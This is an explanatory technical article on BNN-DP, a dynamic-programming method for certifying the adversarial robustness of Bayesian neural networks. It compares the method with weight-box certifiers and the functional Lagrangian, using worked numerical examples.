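# BNN-DP: certifying Bayesian neural networks by dynamic programming (Adams, Patanè, Lahijanian and Laurenti)

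## What it means to certify a Bayesian neural network

BNN-DP is an algorithm that computes guaranteed limits on what a Bayesian neural network (BNN) predicts when someone perturbs its input. The weights of a BNN follow a probability distribution instead of having fixed values. "DP" stands for dynamic programming, which solves a large problem as a sequence of smaller ones. Adams, Patanè and colleagues presented the algorithm at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning.

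BNN-DP is by Steven Adams, Andrea Patanè of Trinity College Dublin, Morteza Lahijanian of the University of Colorado Boulder, and Luca Laurenti. Laurenti is an assistant professor in the centre for systems and control at TU Delft in the Netherlands, and works on stochastic systems, control theory and formal methods (mathematical proofs that a system behaves as specified). According to AI4I's *RDE Labs*, Laurenti also heads a lab on robust autonomous systems at AI4I, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence for Industry in Turin. Adams, the first author, was still at the Delft centre in January 2026, when the same four people published *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*. That paper is typical of Adams's work, which replaces complicated probability distributions with simpler ones and proves a limit on the error. BNN-DP also shows the influence of control theory,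 because it treats a network as a random system that evolves from layer to layer.

### Random weights, one decision

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a network answer wrongly. For example, changing a few pixels in a picture of a 7 may make a digit classifier return 1. Testing a thousand perturbations without finding one that works is weak evidence of safety, because an untested one might work. Certification aims for a proof that covers every allowed perturbation. The allowed perturbed inputs form a set $T$, usually a small box around a test point $x^*$ containing every input whose coordinates each differ from those of $x^*$ by at most some radius $\varepsilon$.

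Training an ordinary network finds one value for each weight. Bayesian training starts from a prior distribution $p(w)$ over the vector $w$ of all weights and biases, and updates it on the training data $D$ by Bayes' rule, $p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$. The updated distribution, called the posterior, puts more probability on weights that fit the data well. Drawing one $w$ from it gives one ordinary network, $f^w$, so a BNN is a probability distribution over ordinary networks. Where the outputs of these networks differ, the data did not determine the answer, and this information about uncertainty is much of the appeal of BNNs for safety-critical uses.

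The output of a realistic network depends non-linearly on its weights, so nobody can compute the exact posterior, and practitioners use an approximate posterior $q$ instead. Adams and colleagues focus on Gaussian variational inference, a training method that adjusts the mean and covariance of a Gaussian to bring it close to the posterior. They allow weights feeding into the same neuron to be correlated but assume that the weights of different neurons are independent.

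A user still needs a single answer, which in this literature goes by the name of the BNN's decision. Bayesian decision theory selects the answer with the smallest expected loss. For regression with squared loss, that answer is the mean output:

$$\hat y(x) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\left[f^w(x)\right]$$

For classification, a function called the softmax first turns each network's raw outputs (the logits) into scores that are positive and sum to 1. If every wrong class costs the same, the best answer is the class with the highest mean score:

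$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_i \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\left[\mathrm{softmax}^{(i)}(f^w(x))\right]$$

The prediction averages the networks' softmax scores rather than taking a majority vote, so a network with a score of 0.99 for a class raises that class's average more than one with a score of 0.51.

### Two kinds of robustness

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "robust" for a population of networks. Both require a safe set $S$ of acceptable outputs.

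*Decision robustness* holds if $\hat y(x) \in S$ for every $x \in T$. BNN-DP uses a version centred on the test point, which requires $\lVert \hat y(x) - \hat y(x^*) \rVert_p \le \gamma$ for every $x \in T$, where the user chooses the threshold $\gamma$. In classification, the practical requirement is that the class stays the same throughout $T$.

*Probabilistic robustness* is a number, the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe on the whole of $T$:

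$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) = \mathrm{Prob}_{w \sim q}\left(\forall x \in T,\; f^w(x) \in S\right)$$

The "for all" sits inside the probability, so a single bad input anywhere in $T$ disqualifies a network.

Either property can hold without the other. Suppose a classifier has classes A and B, A is correct, and one perturbed input $x'$ in $T$ is the worst case for every network in the population. At $x'$, 60% of the networks give A a score of 0.55 and the other 40% give it 0.10. The 60% are safe, so $P_{\text{safe}} = 0.6$. But the mean score of A is $0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.37$, so B gets 0.63 and the BNN wrongly predicts B. Even $P_{\text{safe}} = 0.99$ does not guarantee a correct decision. If 99% of the networks give A a score of 0.501 and the remaining 1% give it 0, the mean is 0.496 and the BNN still predicts B.

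The reverse can happen in a regression network with one weight, $f^w(x) = wx$, where $w$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and $T$ and $S$ both run from −1 to 1. The mean output is 0 at every $x$, so the decision is robust. However, a sampled network stays inside $S$ on all of $T$ only if its weight lies between −1 and 1, which has a probability of about 0.26. Roughly three quarters of the networks are therefore unsafe, but their positive and negative errors cancel in the mean.

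If every network is safe, then so is the decision (at least when $S$ is convex, as Wicker and colleagues assume). If not every network is safe, the decision may or may not be. A system that acts on the averaged prediction needs decision robustness, and one that draws a single network and follows it needs probabilistic robustness. BNN-DP certifies only decision robustness. Wicker and colleagues note this limitation but credit the method with more precise bounds than methods that work on the space of weights.

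### The problem BNN-DP solves

Let $h$ be the identity function for regression or the softmax for classification. For each output $i$, the quantities of interest are the lowest and highest mean output over the input set:

$$\pi_{\min}^{(i)}(T) = \min_{x \in T} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\left[h^{(i)}(f^w(x))\right], \qquad \pi_{\max}^{(i)}(T) = \max_{x \in T} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\left[h^{(i)}(f^w(x))\right]$$

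An exact answer would require two hard computations, one nested in the other. The inner computation averages the output over all the weights. Even a small digit classifier with 784 input pixels, 64 hidden neurons and 10 classes has 50,890 weights and biases, so the average is an integral over 50,890 dimensions, which generally has no closed form. The outer computation searches for the worst $x$ in $T$. The mean output is a non-convex function of $x$, so the search can stop at a low point even though a lower one exists elsewhere. Sampling the weights can estimate the average at one input, but it can't be repeated for all of the infinitely many inputs in $T$.

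BNN-DP therefore computes a guaranteed lower bound on $\pi_{\min}$ and a guaranteed upper bound on $\pi_{\max}$ instead of their exact values, and these bounds are often sufficient. If the two bounds for a regression output are within $\gamma$ of each other, that output cannot vary by more than $\gamma$ over $T$. In classification, if the lower bound on the mean score of the digit 7 is 0.55, then 7 has the highest mean score everywhere in $T$, because the scores sum to 1 and no other digit can exceed 0.45.

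Tools that prove such bounds for ordinary networks already existed, but they need fixed weights, and a BNN's weights are random. Replacing the weights with their means doesn't solve the problem, because the output at the mean weights can differ from the mean output, even for a single neuron. The ReLU activation returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, with $w$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. At $x = 1$, the mean weight of 0 gives an output of 0, but the mean output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.40, because the ReLU sets negative values to 0 and keeps positive ones. A verifier run on the mean weights would therefore prove correct bounds for the network with those weights, but not for the BNN's mean output. Running it on a handful of sampled networks proves bounds only for those networks.

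### Bound propagation on one neuron

BNN-DP borrows its basic tool, bound propagation, from the verification of ordinary networks. It passes guaranteed ranges, instead of single values, through the layers. For example, a neuron with fixed weights might compute $\zeta = 2x_1 - 3x_2$ and then apply a ReLU, where $x_1$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ is between 0.1 and 0.3. The weight on $x_2$ is negative, so $\zeta$ is smallest when $x_1$ is at its low end and $x_2$ is at its high end, which gives $2 \times 0.4 - 3 \times 0.3 = -0.1$. The largest possible $\zeta$ is $2 \times 0.6 - 3 \times 0.1 = 0.9$. After the ReLU, the output lies between 0 and 0.9. The next layer takes that range as its input, and so on to the end of the network.

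This range is exact for a single neuron, but the computed range can be too wide when neurons share inputs. Suppose the next layer subtracts one copy of this neuron from another. The result is always 0, but plain interval arithmetic treats the two copies as if they could vary independently and returns a range from −0.9 to 0.9.

A relaxation is a pair of simpler functions that enclose a harder one from below and above. A better relaxation uses straight lines instead of constants. On the range from −0.1 to 0.9, the ReLU of $\zeta$ never falls below the line $\zeta$ and never rises above the line $0.9\zeta + 0.09$. Because both lines depend on $\zeta$, the $\zeta$ terms mostly cancel in the subtraction, and the difference is at most $(0.9\zeta + 0.09) - \zeta = 0.09 - 0.1\zeta$, which never exceeds 0.1. By symmetry, it never falls below −0.1. The resulting range is nine times narrower, and obtaining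 it only requires keeping track of a few slopes.

Both ranges are sound, meaning that each is guaranteed to contain the true value. Each step may widen the range but never cuts off a possible value. A sound range need not be tight, and even the range from minus infinity to plus infinity is sound. So if a certifier fails to prove robustness, that alone is not evidence that an attack exists, because the bounds may be too loose.

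In a BNN, the multipliers 2 and −3 become random too. Earlier methods such as FL, the baseline in the BNN-DP experiments, handle this by taking the worst case over whole ranges of weights, whereas BNN-DP averages over the weights one layer at a time.

### Proofs and estimates

Guarantees can also be statistical. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska, Laurenti, Patanè and colleagues, 2019) estimates the probability $p$ that some input in $T$ changes a sampled network's prediction, which is essentially one minus the probabilistic robustness defined above. The procedure repeatedly draws a network from the posterior and uses an existing verifier to check whether it is safe on $T$. The fraction $\hat p$ of unsafe networks estimates $p$.

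The guarantee concerns the error of that estimate. The user picks a tolerated error $\theta$ and a tolerated chance of failure $\delta$ in advance, and the procedure ensures that

$$\mathrm{Prob}\left(|\hat p - p| > \theta\right) \le \delta$$

The Chernoff bound gives a sufficient number of samples: $n > \ln(2/\delta)/(2\theta^2)$. Cardelli and colleagues set both tolerances to 0.075, which gives 292 networks. They also check a sharper bound after each sample, which lets them stop after 181 networks or fewer when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. Stricter tolerances require many more networks, each with its own verification run. For an error of 0.01 and a failure chance of one in a thousand, the Chernoff formula gives about 38,000 networks.

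This approach works with any training method that can produce samples of the weights, and its estimates do not accumulate looseness. But unlike a sound bound, the estimate can be wrong, with a probability that the user has accepted beforehand. The approach is also limited by the check it applies to each network. In their tests on bounded perturbations, Cardelli and colleagues let only one small feature of each image vary, because the verifier did not scale further. For the full set of handwritten digits they replaced the verifier with known attacks, so "safe" there means only that the attack failed.

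Whether robustness is proved or estimated, the result applies to $q$ rather than to the exact posterior, so every certificate that BNN-DP issues is a theorem about $q$. The choice of approximation can matter a good deal. Cardelli and colleagues trained the same architecture in three ways to tell ones from sevens, with similar accuracy. Under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that assumes no particular shape for the posterior, and under variational inference, robustness declined smoothly as the perturbations grew. Under dropout, which approximates the posterior by switching neurons off at random, it fell abruptly from 1 to 0, possibly because dropout understated the uncertainty in the weights. A certificate for one of these networks would be little guide to the other two, or to the exact posterior that all three approximate. It would still apply to the network in use, because a deployed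 BNN makes its predictions from $q$.

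## Earlier methods that search the space of weights

One way to extend an ordinary verifier to a BNN is to give it a range of values for each weight. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in a certifier. Laurenti and Patanè worked on both this paper and the later BNN-DP. The certifier targets probabilistic robustness, the probability that a sampled network is safe on all of $T$. Each weight vector is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and its network is either safe or not, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the probability that $q$ gives to the set of safe points. That set cannot be computed exactly, but the probability of any part that a verifier can prove safe is a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$.

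### Certifying boxes of weights

The algorithm draws a weight vector from $q$ and builds a box around it whose width in each dimension depends on how much that weight varies. It propagates this box and the input set $T$ through the network together, which gives a range containing the output of every network in the box on every input in $T$. If the range lies inside the safe set $S$, the algorithm keeps the box; otherwise, it discards it. After many draws, it adds up the probability of the boxes it kept.

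Bound propagation needs a small change to push two boxes through at once, because a layer multiplies weights by activations and now both vary. The product of two intervals is smallest and largest at their corners, so checking four products per connection is enough. For the neuron $2x_1 - 3x_2$ from the previous section, with $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, letting each weight move by 0.2 in either direction widens the range of the sum from [−0.1, 0.9] to [−0.24, 1.04]. For tighter, linear bounds, Wicker and colleagues use the fact that $(w - w^L)(z - z^L) \ge 0$ whenever $w^L$ and $z^L$ are the lower ends of the two intervals. Multiplying this out gives $wz \ge w^L z + z^L w - w^L z^L$, and the right-hand side is linear in $w$ and $z$.

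The last step is easy if $q$ is a Gaussian with independent weights. A box $B$ with sides $[l_j, u_j]$ then has probability

$$q(B) = \prod_{j=1}^{n}\left[\Phi\left(\frac{u_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{l_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)\right]$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of weight $j$, $n$ is the number of weights, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the safe boxes $B_1, \dots, B_M$ do not overlap, $P_{\text{safe}} \ge \sum_i q(B_i)$.

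The one-weight network $f^w(x) = wx$ from the previous section illustrates the procedure. Its weight $w$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, $T$ and $S$ both run from −1 to 1, and the true $P_{\text{safe}}$ is about 0.26. Suppose the first draw is 0.2 and the box around it extends 0.5 to either side, from −0.3 to 0.7. The output then stays between −0.7 and 0.7, so the box is safe and contributes a probability of 0.13. If the second draw is 0.9, its box runs from 0.4 to 1.4 and the output can reach 1.4, so the algorithm discards the whole box. More than half of the weights in that box are safe.

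The extended paper by Wicker and colleagues adds an upper bound, which it obtains by collecting boxes in which every network is unsafe and subtracting their probability from 1. It also adapts the method to decision robustness. For this purpose a box need not be safe. The algorithm finds the worst output in each box, averages these values by the boxes' probabilities, and assigns the worst conceivable value to all the probability that the boxes miss:

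$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\left[h(f^w(x))\right] \;\ge\; \sum_i q(B_i)\min_{x'\in T,\; w\in B_i} h(f^w(x')) \;+\; h_{\min}\Big(1-\sum_i q(B_i)\Big)\quad\text{for all } x\in T$$

For a softmax score, $h_{\min}$ is 0. If the boxes hold 90% of the posterior and the correct class scores at least 0.7 in all of them, its mean score is at least 0.63, so the decision is safe. If they hold only 60%, the bound drops to 0.42, which is too low to rule out another class. In regression, the output has no lowest possible value, so the formula gives no finite bound if the boxes leave any of a Gaussian posterior uncovered.

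When a posterior consists of a finite list of sampled networks, such as those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the boxes can cover all of its probability, because each box can shrink to a single point.

### Too many weights for the boxes

Coverage is the main difficulty with Gaussian posteriors, because the formula for $q(B)$ multiplies one factor per weight. A box that reaches 3 standard deviations either side of the mean contains 99.73% of each weight's distribution. With 1,000 weights it contains $0.9973^{1000}$, or about 7%, of the posterior, and with 10,000 weights about two parts in a trillion. No box of the same size contains more, so covering 90% of the posterior with 10,000 weights would take hundreds of billions of boxes. Wicker and colleagues write that the number of samples must grow quadratically with the number of hidden neurons. But Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) point out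 in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* that, for boxes of fixed width, the formula implies the number must grow exponentially with the number of weights.

Wider boxes hold more probability, but they make the propagated bounds much looser. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and the weights are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$. Positive and negative deviations mostly cancel, so the sum has a standard deviation of only $10\sigma$. But a box of ±3 standard deviations per weight includes the case where all 100 weights are $3\sigma$ above their means, which shifts the sum by $300\sigma$, or 30 of its own standard deviations. The bounds must cover this case even though it practically never happens.

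Batten and colleagues therefore propose two algorithms that enlarge each box. The first starts with a small box and expands it step by step until the safety check fails. The second also uses the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights to expand the box further in directions that seem harmless. For the same sampled weights, both do at least as well as boxes of a fixed size, and Batten and colleagues report bounds up to 40% tighter.

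While preparing this comparison, they found an error in the code for the 2020 paper. The code added up the coverage of all boxes separately for each weight and only then multiplied across weights. For example, if two weights range over a square divided into four equally probable quarters, and the safe boxes are the lower left and upper right quarters, the boxes hold half the probability. The faulty code returns 1, because together the boxes cover the full range of each weight. The published values of $P_{\text{safe}}$ were therefore too high, although the theory behind them was correct.

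With the error fixed, Batten and colleagues compared the three algorithms on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They gave each algorithm the same number of bound-propagation runs per image and tuned the width of the fixed boxes by grid search. The table shows the average certified lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$, in percent, for five of their nine networks.

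| Network | Input radius $\varepsilon$ | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 hidden layer of 128 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| MNIST, 1 hidden layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 256 | 0.001 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

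Growing the boxes helps a lot on the one-layer networks but hardly at all on the largest one. The CIFAR-10 result is the most informative because its radius was 0, so input perturbations did not contribute to the gap between the 72% of images the BNN classified correctly and the best certified average of 35.6%.

The MNIST networks in the table, which came from the 2020 paper, were also unusually easy cases because their weights had standard deviations of only about $10^{-5}$. The smallest network has 101,770 weights and biases, so a box around the mean must extend about 5.3 standard deviations each way to hold 99% of the posterior. That is a change of about 0.00005 per weight, so all the networks in the box are nearly the same. This supports the objection by Adams and colleagues that weight sets work only for small networks or small posterior variance.

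The results of the largest experiment in the extended paper are hard to reconcile with the formula for $q(B)$. Wicker and colleagues divided the input space of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, made up of 40 BNNs, into 1.8 million regions and reported a certified $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.98 for 74% of them. Each network had four inputs, 125 hidden neurons and five outputs, for a total of 1,255 weights and biases, and the method used five boxes of ±2.5 standard deviations. Together, the boxes hold less than a millionth of a Gaussian posterior's probability, so these settings cannot produce a lower bound of 0.98.

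Newer work has not removed the obstacle. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) also looks for safe and unsafe regions, using a "boundary-aware subdivision strategy", but it covers deep networks in general, not BNNs. Batten and colleagues expect that as networks grow, drawing many boxes will help less and proving one large box safe will matter more.

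### Changing the network to fit the proof

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, had already used a single box, centred on the mean weights. They change the posterior instead of bounding how much of it is safe. After proving that every network in the box is safe, they reject any weights sampled from outside it.

Their check is also exact for fully connected ReLU networks. They write a set of constraints that has a solution if and only if some network in the box gives an unsafe output. For controllers that run indefinitely, they train a second network to define a region of system states. A solver then checks that the region contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and that every controller in the box keeps the system inside it.

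On three small control tasks, the full method proved safety for weight boxes extending 0.5 to 2 standard deviations either side of the mean. Restricting the weights to these boxes removes some of the uncertainty that the BNN was supposed to express. A Gaussian weight cut off at 0.5 standard deviations, for example, keeps less than a third of its original spread.

Exact checks like this one are unlikely to scale. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), a study of hardware faults that corrupt stored weights, proves that deciding whether a ReLU network is safe for a whole set of weights is complete for ∀ℝ, the class of problems that amount to deciding whether a statement about polynomial inequalities is true for all real numbers. This makes it at least as hard as any problem in coNP. The proof allows one stored weight to serve many connections, as in a convolutional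 layer, a case that Lechner and colleagues' constraints do not cover.

### The mean of the minimum

For decision robustness, unlimited computing power would not be enough to make weight sets tight. Suppose infinitely fine boxes covered the entire posterior and bound propagation were exact. Each box would then contain a single network, and the lower bound would be the average of each network's own minimum over $T$. The true answer is the minimum over $T$ of the average, and

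$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\left[\min_{x\in T} h(f^w(x))\right] \;\le\; \min_{x\in T}\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\left[h(f^w(x))\right]$$

For any input $x'$ in $T$, each network's minimum is at most its output at $x'$, so the average minimum is at most the average output at $x'$. This holds for every $x'$, so the average minimum is at most the lowest average output over $T$.

The two sides differ when different networks have different worst inputs. In the example $f^w(x) = wx$, networks with positive weights reach their minimum at $x = -1$ and networks with negative weights at $x = 1$. The average of these minima is $-3\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about −2.39, and by symmetry the average of the maxima is about 2.39. The mean output is 0 at every $x$, but even perfect boxes would give it a range nearly 4.8 wide.

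The inequality is not a problem when the goal is probabilistic robustness, which is already defined using each network's own worst input. Weight sets are therefore well suited to computing $P_{\text{safe}}$ but poorly suited to analyzing the averaged decision.

### The functional Lagrangian

FL, the baseline BNN-DP is compared with, does not have this ceiling. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues at DeepMind developed it in *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021). In classification, it certifies that the mean softmax score of the correct class is at least as high as that of every other class throughout $T$. It can also certify that a BNN's predictions remain uncertain on inputs unlike its training data, by proving that no class has a mean score above some threshold. The framework also covers dropout networks and random input noise.

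The idea is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer. Let $z$ be the hidden activations, which are random because the first layer's weights are. Let $y$ be the logits and $c(y)$ the quantity to bound, such as a wrong class's score minus the correct one's. Choose any function $\lambda(z)$. Adding and subtracting it changes nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}[c(y)\mid x] = \mathbb{E}[\lambda(z)\mid x] + \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[c(y)\mid z]-\lambda(z)\,\big|\,x\,\big]$$

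An average never exceeds a maximum, so

$$\max_{x\in T}\mathbb{E}[c(y)\mid x]\;\le\;\max_{x\in T}\mathbb{E}[\lambda(z)\mid x]+\max_{z\in Z}\big(\mathbb{E}[c(y)\mid z]-\lambda(z)\big)$$

where $Z$ is a box that contains every possible value of $z$. One hard problem has become two easier ones, each involving a single layer of random weights. In optimisation, this is called a dual formulation, and $\lambda$ plays the role of a Lagrange multiplier, except that it is a function rather than a number. Every choice of $\lambda$ gives a valid upper bound, so FL can search for a good one by gradient descent.

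If $\lambda(z)$ equals $\mathbb{E}[c(y)\mid z]$, the second term vanishes and the bound is exact. A deeper network needs one function per layer. Berrada and colleagues prove that the bound is again exact if each function is the average of the next layer's function over the weights between the two layers. BNN-DP starts from the same recursion but approximates it differently.

In their BNN experiments, Berrada and colleagues use linear functions, which give closed-form solutions for the intermediate layers. The softmax requires a separate search, in which the number of computations grows as $3^d$ for $d$ classes, reaching about 59,000 for ten digits. A linear function cannot follow a curved one closely, and the largest mismatch anywhere in $Z$ loosens the bound. FL computes $Z$ by bound propagation over ranges of weights, so $Z$ has the same looseness as weight sets and widens as the posterior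 variance grows. Adams and colleagues attribute FL's loose bounds to this worst case over weights at each layer. Berrada and colleagues also list the dependence on these intermediate ranges as a limitation.

FL still clearly improved on plain bound propagation. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, it raised the share of images with a certified decision from 60.2% to 74.6%, but added about 520 seconds to the original 16.

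### What truncation leaves out

FL also requires $Z$ to be bounded. If $z$ could take any value, a linear $\lambda$ with nonzero slope would make the second maximum infinite, because softmax scores stay between 0 and 1 while $\lambda(z)$ does not. Gaussian weights are unbounded, so Berrada and colleagues truncate each weight's distribution at 3 standard deviations. Their certificates are sound for the truncated network but not for the original Gaussian posterior.

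Adams and colleagues object that this discards nearly all of the posterior. They say that for two hidden layers of 48 neurons, FL at 3 standard deviations verifies only 0.1% of it. This is consistent with a direct calculation. With one or two inputs and one output, such a network has about 2,500 weights and biases, and $0.9973^{2500}$ is about 0.0012. For the MNIST network with 512 hidden neurons, which has 407,050 weights and biases, the same calculation gives a share of around $10^{-478}$.

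Truncation is less drastic than these figures suggest. A typical draw for the smaller network has about seven of its 2,500 weights beyond 3 standard deviations, most of them only just beyond, so the discarded networks are similar to the ones that remain. The mean output may therefore change very little, but FL does not prove this.

The objection is much weaker at 5 standard deviations, a cut-off that Adams and colleagues also used in their comparison. Each weight then exceeds the limit with a probability of about six in ten million, so the cut-off covers about 99.9% of the smaller network's posterior and about 79% of the MNIST network's. The bound is still not sound for the full Gaussian, but in classification it would become sound if networks outside the cut-off were given the worst possible score, as in the weight-set method. For the smaller network, this would lower a certified mean score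 by at most 0.0015. The correction does not work for regression, which has no worst possible output to assign.

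## How BNN-DP works, layer by layer

BNN-DP starts from the layer-by-layer averages that would make FL's bound exact, and bounds each one above and below with simpler functions. It averages over all values of the Gaussian weights, so it doesn't need to truncate them.

### A random process with layers as time steps

Adams and colleagues treat the network as the kind of system that control engineers study, in which a rule turns the state at one time step into the state at the next. The layers are the time steps and the activations are the state. They credit this view to a 2021 paper on residual networks by Marchi, Gharesifard and Tabuada, and Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) review it in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*. The view suits residual networks especially well, because each of their layers adds a correction to its input, much as a standard numerical method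 for differential equations adds a small change at each time step. In a BNN the rule at each step is random, so the activations form a random process.

For a network with $K$ hidden layers and ReLU activations, the process is

$$z_0 = x, \qquad \zeta_k = W_{k-1}\,(z_{k-1}, 1), \qquad z_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(\zeta_k), \qquad f^w(x) = \zeta_{K+1}$$

Here $W_{k-1}$ is a random matrix of weights and biases, and the extra 1 multiplies the biases. The vector $\zeta_k$ holds the pre-activations, the weighted sums that enter the ReLU.

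The value function $V_k(z)$ is the mean final output when the activations at layer $k$ equal $z$, averaged over the weights of all later layers. Theorem 1 of the BNN-DP paper computes these functions from the output backwards:

$$V_K(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[h(W_K(z,1))\right], \qquad V_{k-1}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[V_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{k-1}(z,1))\big)\right]$$

The last function in the recursion, $V_0(x)$, equals $\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}[h(f^w(x))]$, the quantity to bound.

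The proof is short. The weights $W_{k-1}$ are independent of those in earlier layers, so $V_{k-1}(z_{k-1}) = \mathbb{E}[V_k(z_k) \mid z_{k-1}]$. By the law of total expectation, the average of a conditional average is the overall average, so $\mathbb{E}[V_{k-1}(z_{k-1})] = \mathbb{E}[V_k(z_k)]$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[h(f^w(x))] = \mathbb{E}[V_K(z_K)] = \dots = \mathbb{E}[V_0(z_0)] = V_0(x)$$

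Dynamic programming often involves a choice at every step, such as which road to take next on the shortest route. Here the only choice is the input $x$, and the worst case over $T$ is taken last, after all the averaging. *Certification of iterative predictions in Bayesian neural networks* (2021) had already combined backward recursion with bound propagation, but its steps were time steps of a system whose behaviour a BNN predicts. It computed lower bounds on the probability that the system reaches a goal while avoiding unsafe states.

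### Why bounding each value function is enough

The value functions are generally curved and have no simple formula, so BNN-DP keeps a lower bound $\check V_k$ and an upper bound $\hat V_k$ on each. Averaging preserves order. If $\check V_k \le V_k \le \hat V_k$ everywhere, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\check V_k(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{k-1}(z,1)))\right] \le V_{k-1}(z) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\hat V_k(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{k-1}(z,1)))\right]$$

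BNN-DP can therefore replace $V_k$ with its bounds, average them, simplify the result and repeat until it reaches the input. There, the minimum of $\check V_0$ over $T$ is a sound lower bound on $\pi_{\min}$, and the maximum of $\hat V_0$ over $T$ is a sound upper bound on $\pi_{\max}$.

The averaging also limits how errors build up. If $\hat V_k$ is far above $V_k$ only for rare activations, the error hardly affects the exact average of $\hat V_k$, whereas in FL the full error can carry over into the bound.

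### A network with two weights

Suppose a network has one input $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1, one hidden ReLU neuron and no biases. The hidden weight is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the output weight is Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.

The recursion begins at the output. If the hidden activation is $z$, the mean output is $V_1(z) = 2z$, whatever the variance of the output weight. One layer back, the pre-activation is Gaussian with mean $x$ and standard deviation $0.5x$. Its mean after the ReLU is about $1.0042x$, slightly more than $x$ because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. So $V_0(x) \approx 2.0085x$, and the mean output ranges from 1.808 to 2.209, a width of 0.40.

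A single weight box extending 3 standard deviations each way gives a much wider output range. The hidden weight can be anywhere from −0.5 to 2.5, so the activation lies between 0 and 2.75. The output weight can be anywhere from −1 to 5, so the output lies between −2.75 and 13.75, a width of 16.5. Splitting the box would narrow this range. With only two weights, infinitely many tiny boxes covering the whole posterior would reduce the width to about 0.405, close to the recursion's width. But the number of boxes needed grows exponentially with the number of weights, and the recursion avoids that growth.

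### One step back through a layer

In general, BNN-DP has an affine bound on $V_k$, such as $\hat V_k(z) = a \cdot z + b$, and needs one on $V_{k-1}$. For fixed activations $z$ at layer $k-1$, each pre-activation $\zeta_i$ at layer $k$ is a weighted sum of Gaussians and therefore Gaussian itself. If $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ are the mean and covariance of the weights and bias feeding into neuron $i$, the mean and variance of $\zeta_i$ are

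$$m_i(z) = \mu_i \cdot (z,1), \qquad s_i(z) = (z,1)\,\Sigma_i\,(z,1)^{\top}$$

The average of an affine function depends only on the mean of each activation. All that remains is the mean of a rectified Gaussian, meaning a Gaussian after a ReLU. For mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$g(\mu,\sigma) = \int_{-\mu/\sigma}^{\infty} (\mu + \sigma t)\,\varphi(t)\,dt = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

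where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal. An integral over all the weights of the layer has become one closed formula per neuron:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat V_k(z_k) \mid z_{k-1}=z\right] = b + \sum_i a_i\, g\!\left(m_i(z), \sqrt{s_i(z)}\right)$$

This is a curved function of $z$, but BNN-DP needs an affine one for the next step. It uses the convexity of the mean activation in $z$, meaning that its graph curves upwards. This holds because the ReLU of a weighted sum is convex in $z$ for any fixed weights, and an average of convex functions is convex.

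A convex function never falls below its tangents, so a tangent at any point gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, an affine function that is at least as high as a convex function at every corner of a box stays above it throughout the box, but a box for 64 neurons has $2^{64}$ corners. Adams and colleagues avoid checking them by working with the two arguments of $g$, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Because $g$ is also convex in $(\mu, \sigma)$, a plane that is at least as high as $g$ at the four corners of a rectangle of possible means and standard deviations stays above $g$ throughout the rectangle. The mean is already affine in $z$. For the standard deviation, they bound the quadratic $s_i(z)$ from above by an affine function and then bound the square root by its tangent. Where a coefficient $a_i$ is negative, the upper bound on $V_{k-1}$ uses the lower bound on $g$,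 and the lower bound on $V_{k-1}$ uses the upper bound on $g$.

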